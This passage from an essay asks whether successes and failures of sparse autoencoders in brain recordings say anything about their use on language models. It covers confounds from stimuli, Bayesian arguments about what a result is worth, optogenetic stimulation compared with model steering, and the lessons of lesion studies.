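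An SAE might therefore recover a signal without explaining a computation. Recovering the signal is enough for some purposes. Smith and colleagues point out that debugging a model, or noticing that it is being deceptive, might need only a decent approximation of what it computes.

The chip would also be a useful test for SAEs. Researchers could fit one to the transistor records and count how many of the 25 signals it finds and how many of its latents correspond to nothing on the chip. The simulator produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of simulated activity, which should be plenty. The test might also expose a weakness in the sparsity assumption. Each of the chip's registers holds a number from 0 to 255 on eight wires, and that number is a weighted sum of the wires' values. It therefore has a direction, but it is rarely zero, so there is no particular reason to expect a method that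 looks for sparse signals to find it.

Jonas and Kording admit that the brain is not a processor and that generalising from one to the other requires care. Transistors behave predictably and come in one type, whereas neurons are noisy and come in hundreds of types. But they argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse, so they see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on brains. A neural network that learned its own solution, like the artificial networks in AI, may suit SAEs better than a chip that engineers designed, so failure on the chip alone would not show that SAEs fail on neural networks.

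### One method in two unlike systems

A second argument rests on the differences between brains and language models. Brains evolved and are made of noisy, living cells, while engineers train language models by adjusting billions of numbers. If the same procedure splits both into parts that people can name, the simplest explanation might be that both store information in the same way, as sparse features along directions. SAEs would then work in AI because they match this way of storing information, and not because of some quirk of today's networks. Ba sees a growing convergence between the two fields, and Klindt and colleagues treat mixed selectivity in brains and polysemanticity in AI as one phenomenon. Some support for a shared code within AI comes from Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), in which SAEs found largely the same features in different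 models.

However, much of the apparent agreement between brains and AI arises because researchers imposed sparsity on both. A TopK autoencoder returns a sparse code for any input, even random noise, so we learn nothing about either system from finding sparse codes in both. It would be better evidence if sparse codes reconstructed both brain recordings and language model activations much better than they reconstructed matching artificial data with no sparse features.

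The agreement could also come from the stimuli. Olshausen and Field obtained edges like those in V1 from photographs alone. If an SAE finds edges in both the visual cortex and an image model, those edges may reflect only the pictures that both process. The same applies to faces, food and surfing. Untrained networks can also yield latents that are easy to describe, because the input already has structure.

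In a better experiment, researchers would teach monkeys and an image network to sort abstract shapes into two groups whose members don't look alike. They would fit SAEs to the monkeys' brain recordings and to the network's activations, before and after training. If latents for the two groups appeared only after training, in both the monkeys and the network, the shapes' appearance couldn't explain them. That would be better evidence that brains and networks represent what they have learned in a similar way, though only for one kind of learning.

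The way researchers judge success in brains can also depend on AI models. Klindt and colleagues scored brain directions with LPIPS, which is based on an image network, and Wasserman and colleagues added brain responses that an image network had helped to predict. A method could look good in both brains and AI because the same kind of AI model influenced both results.

### What a failure in the brain would show

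If successes in brains count as support for SAEs, failures there should presumably count against them. A general method for finding features in neural systems should find orientation in V1, where neuroscientists know it is present. If it doesn't, there is less reason to trust it in a language model, where nobody can check its results.

A brain recording, unlike the activity of an artificial network, can be too partial and noisy for any method to succeed. In *BrainExplore*, for example, independent component analysis did badly on one person's measured fMRI responses until the researchers added predicted responses to its training data. A researcher who had stopped at the first result would have rejected the method when the problem was the data.

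A single result in brains can be weak evidence about SAEs, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that SAEs find real features. If they do, they return convincing latents from half of all brain recordings, because the other half are too poor. If they don't, they still return convincing latents 40% of the time, because of the stimuli or the method's own biases. A success then raises the researcher's confidence from 50% to 56%, and a failure lowers it to 45%. If strict controls cut the false successes from 40% to 5%, a success would raise confidence to 91%, but a failure would lower it only to 34%. Better controls therefore make successes much more informative, but researchers also need better recordings to make failures informative.

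For SAEs in AI, all these shifts should be smaller, since the method could work in one system and not in the other.

To test whether a failure comes from the recording, researchers could take a language model in which an SAE finds a known feature, keep only as many units and samples as an hour of spike recording provides (say, 200 and 72,000), add noise like that in spike counts, and train the SAE again. If the SAE no longer finds the feature, failing to find an equally strong feature in a real recording of that size means very little. If it still finds the feature, the recording's size and noise are unlikely to explain the failure, although the brain might represent the feature differently.

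Some failures in brains would still be worrying for AI, because they come from the SAE's objective and would occur even with perfect data. For example, an SAE may split one continuous variable into many latents. Smith and colleagues list several other faults in AI, including missing features and latents that don't respond to some of the inputs they supposedly represent. Recording errors can't explain these faults, because AI researchers can read every unit exactly. Their negative results are therefore stronger evidence about SAEs than almost any failure in a brain could be.

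### Stimulation as a causal test

A latent can follow a variable closely even if the rest of the system never uses that latent. Many researchers therefore think the only decisive test is to intervene, by changing the activity along a direction and seeing whether behaviour changes as predicted. AI researchers routinely do this with ablation and with steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activity while the model runs. Anthropic reported in 2023 that artificially activating a feature changed a model's behaviour in predictable ways.

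The nearest equivalent in a brain is patterned optical stimulation. Researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that makes them fire when light hits them. They then shape a laser beam so that it reaches only chosen cells, often while filming the same cells with calcium imaging. This is more selective than the experiment by Cone and colleagues, in which light activated a whole type of neuron. The table's entries for stimulation are rough.

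| | Steering or ablation in an AI model | Patterned optical stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can change | Every unit | Usually tens of neurons at once, sometimes more |
| Size of the change | Exact | Approximate, and different from cell to cell |
| Lowering activity | As easy as raising it | Requires a different light-sensitive protein |
| Comparison without the change | Exact repeat of the same moment | Average over other trials |
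| Directions tested in a day | Thousands | A few |

A direction from an SAE is hard to reproduce with light. Suppose a latent's direction raises one neuron's activity by 0.6 and lowers another's by 0.8. Light that can only excite neurons will move the activity along (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the intended direction, so the experiment would test a different pattern. The dictionary also covers only the recorded neurons, while the natural pattern probably involves thousands more. If the animal doesn't react, the direction may be wrong, or the stimulation may have reproduced too little of it.

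Klindt, Tolooshams, Wasserman and their colleagues analysed recordings and did not stimulate neurons along the directions or components they found. Freeman and colleagues did intervene, but on the decoder POYO+, so their ablations changed its predictions and not an animal's behaviour.

A first experiment could use mice trained to report whether stripes are moving left or right. Researchers would fit an SAE to recordings from V1, pick a latent for leftward motion, and stimulate its neurons while the screen is blank. If the mice report leftward motion, the pattern can affect what they perceive or decide. To credit the SAE, the researchers would also have to show that its direction works better than simpler ones. They could stimulate the same neurons with the strengths shuffled among them, and then the neurons that individually prefer leftward motion most, using the same total amount of light.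 In language models, SAE directions don't have an obvious advantage over single neurons, given how well Shone and Dunlap's neurons steer the models.

Successful steering is also weaker evidence than it seems. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the strength at which it is added. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so ordinary SAE directions may not have them. Still, someone who had tried one of these vectors at a single strength would have confidently mislabelled it. Experiments in animals should therefore test directions at several strengths, both alone and in pairs.

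Removing parts can also mislead, as Jonas and Kording showed when they disabled the chip's transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped every game from starting. Each of the remaining transistors stopped only some games, so a researcher could have claimed to have found a Donkey Kong transistor. That label would have been wrong, even though the interventions were clean and the causal effects were real, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, that some games needed and others didn't.

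Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one kind of sum. Researchers could similarly test an SAE direction in several tasks that should all depend on the same feature. Changing activity along a direction for leftward motion should bias a mouse's reports of motion whether it answers by licking or by turning a wheel, but should not affect its answers in a task about brightness. AI researchers can run the equivalent test on thousands of latents in a language model, so they don't need to wait for results from mice.
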